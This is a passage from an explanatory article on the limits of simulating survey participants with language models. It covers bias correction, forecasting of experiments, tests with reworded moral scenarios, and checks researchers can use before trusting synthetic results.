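The method doesn't assume that the model is accurate, but it does require that both groups come from the same population or that the researcher know how to weight them. The model must not have been trained on their answers. The human sample must also be large enough to measure the model's error, because the guarantee applies to large samples and not to every individual study. If everyone surveyed is a student, the basic method corrects the model toward students, whatever population the researcher meant to study.

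The amount of human data saved depends on the correlation r between the model's predictions and people's answers. With a very large synthetic sample and the best λ, n people give as precise an estimate as n / (1 − r²) people would without the model.

| Correlation between predictions and answers | 100 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 104 |
| 0.35 | 114 |
| 0.50 | 133 |
| 0.70 | 196 |

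The digital twins had an average correlation of 0.20, which would barely reduce the number of people needed. The formula also implies that the method removes any error that is the same for everyone. But if a model gives everyone the same answer, its predictions can't correlate with anything, and the synthetic sample adds nothing. In the leaflet example, the correction would remove the bias from the model's 99 percent, but the agency would still need almost as many people as before.

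Published reductions in the number of people needed are also modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones. The result was no more precise than 11,275 human decisions would have given. In two large social surveys with 100 human answers each, the effective sample size grew by up to 14 percent. With the maximum gain, a researcher who would otherwise need 1,000 people would need about 880.

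That may be worthwhile when participants are expensive, as in some medical research. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) examine when several corrections of this kind make experiments more precise. They also provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions. Hullman and colleagues point out that the extra complexity may not seem worth the trouble when the gain in precision is small or the human sample is large enough to answer the question.

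### Simulations as forecasts

Clearly distinguishing measurement from forecasting makes it easier to judge the case for simulation. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, a skeptical post written for a graduate class, asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A forecaster can use any model that works, without interviewing anyone, because the election result will show whether the forecast was right. But a measurement has to be tied to something that exists, and a synthetic sample contains no opinions to measure.

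Simulations have done well at forecasting experiments. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, Luke Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4 and leading open-weight models predicted the effects in American survey experiments well. Across 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, the correlations between predicted and actual effects were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts gave more accurate results than either alone.

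These results support using a model to choose which interventions to test. A team that has 20 versions of a vaccination message but can afford to test only five could have the model rank them, then test the top five on people. The model's overestimates matter less here, since doubling every effect leaves the ranking unchanged.

A model is less useful for deciding whether an effect exists at all. Suppose 10 of a team's 100 ideas work. Simulations with the model show an effect for 8 of those 10, but also for 70 percent of the 90 that don't work, which is within the range that Cui and colleagues found for effects that were not significant in people. The team then has 71 promising ideas, of which only 8, or 11 percent, work, compared with 10 percent if it had picked ideas at random. Small effects are especially difficult. In four simulated experiments that Hullman and colleagues cite, the model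 predicted the right direction for 10 of 12 effects and failed on two of the smaller ones.

Anthis and colleagues consider simulations ready for pilot and exploratory studies and expect that researchers can fix many of the current faults. *Social Science Moves In Silico*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, reports that Anthis thinks one more year of work could bring substantial improvements. The evidence on newer models is less encouraging so far. In one test, recent releases were no better than their predecessors at imitating Lithuanian employees.

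### When a small change in wording reverses the meaning

Critics doubt that models that match people's answers on familiar material will also do so on new material. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this with 30 moral scenarios on which GPT-3.5 had agreed closely with people. They changed a few words or a single letter in each scenario, which altered its meaning but kept the text similar. Then 374 people rated either the original or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The table shows average ratings before and after the change for people and a mini version of GPT-4.

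| Original | New version | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win | Running in a marathon to win | −2.5 → 1.2 | −3.8 → −3.9 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
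| Setting traps for stray cats | Setting traps for rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 for the original scenarios and 0.53 for the new versions. GPT-4 mostly repeated its earlier judgments, and its ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.54 for people. The correlation between versions was 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.83 for Centaur, neither significantly different from the human figure after correction for multiple tests. In a further analysis, however, both models responded to the changes differently from people.

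A format-sensitive model can change its answer when only the order of the options changes, yet keep it when a new word reverses the meaning. Schröder and colleagues attribute their result to language models generalizing to similar text and not necessarily to similar meanings. However, the mini version of GPT-4 is a small, older model, and a current one would probably notice that running a marathon isn't cheating. The result is therefore better evidence against relying on a correlation of 0.99 with familiar scenarios than against every future model.

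The result from Schröder and colleagues is compatible with GPT-4's success with unpublished experiments. Those experiments were new studies of a familiar kind, in which Americans read a text and answered survey questions. Schröder and colleagues chose changes that would separate the wording from the meaning. A model can do well on the first kind of study and badly on the second, so researchers need to know which kind theirs resembles.

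Lin's *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* criticizes how researchers interpret even a good match between models and people. One fallacy is to treat the match as an explanation of human behavior. In the reading test, for example, randomly changing correct answers to wrong ones produced about the same distribution of scores as simulating a limit on memory, but random changes don't explain how people read. Another fallacy is to assume that a social identity determines what a person thinks, and persona prompts based on a few demographic labels encourage this assumption.

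The two sides disagree less about practice than their papers' titles suggest. Lin accepts models for role-play and quick tests of hypotheses if researchers validate the output against human data. Schröder and colleagues accept them for brainstorming and pilot testing, but not as the source of a study's main data.

### Checks before trusting a synthetic study

Researchers should decide what the simulation is for before they run it, because a model that ranks interventions well may still be wrong about the size of their effects or the spread of the answers. Cummins recommends registering the purpose, the human benchmark and the measure of success in advance. Otherwise, researchers with 252 versions of the simulation to choose from can easily find one that appears to work.

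New test items should change more than names and numbers. The mathematics problems that replaced doubling with steady growth and the reworded moral scenarios were effective because they changed the right response while keeping the text almost the same. Including a few factual questions that real participants often get wrong also helps. If nearly all the synthetic participants answer them correctly, as the digital twins did with hidden fees, researchers can't use the simulation to find out what people would learn from a leaflet or a lesson.

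Researchers should analyze each option order separately before averaging, because an effect that appears in only one order is probably a product of the format. The same applies to response formats, since results can differ depending on whether the model answers with a letter, a number, free text or an estimate of how a group would answer. Cummins suggests showing readers the results of every reasonable version side by side.

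Researchers should compare standard deviations and whole distributions as well as averages. The twins' average ratings of fairness were almost exactly right, but their answers varied half as much as people's. Researchers should also report effects in the original units as well as in Cohen's d. To plan a human sample, they can divide the simulated difference by a human standard deviation from earlier research. In the invented policy example, this gives 0.5 / 1.5 and restores the sample of 140. Even a realistic spread doesn't prove that the simulated people differ in realistic ways, because some methods, such as semantic similarity rating, create some of the spread by formula.

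Gui and Toubia's fill-in-the-blank test can reveal the model's unstated assumptions. Before simulating a price experiment, the researcher can ask the model for the customer's income, the type of store and the price of other products. If the answers change with the product's price, the experiment varies more than that price.

The results also need baselines. In some of the earlier tests, an even split, a simple regression and a second sample of real people all did better than language models, and a correlation or an accuracy score is hard to interpret without such comparisons. The human data used for the final comparison should be separate from the data used to choose the prompt. Schröder and colleagues also advise recording every prompt, setting and model version. Even then, as Bickley points out, a company can change or retire a model without notice, after which nobody can run the same study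 again.
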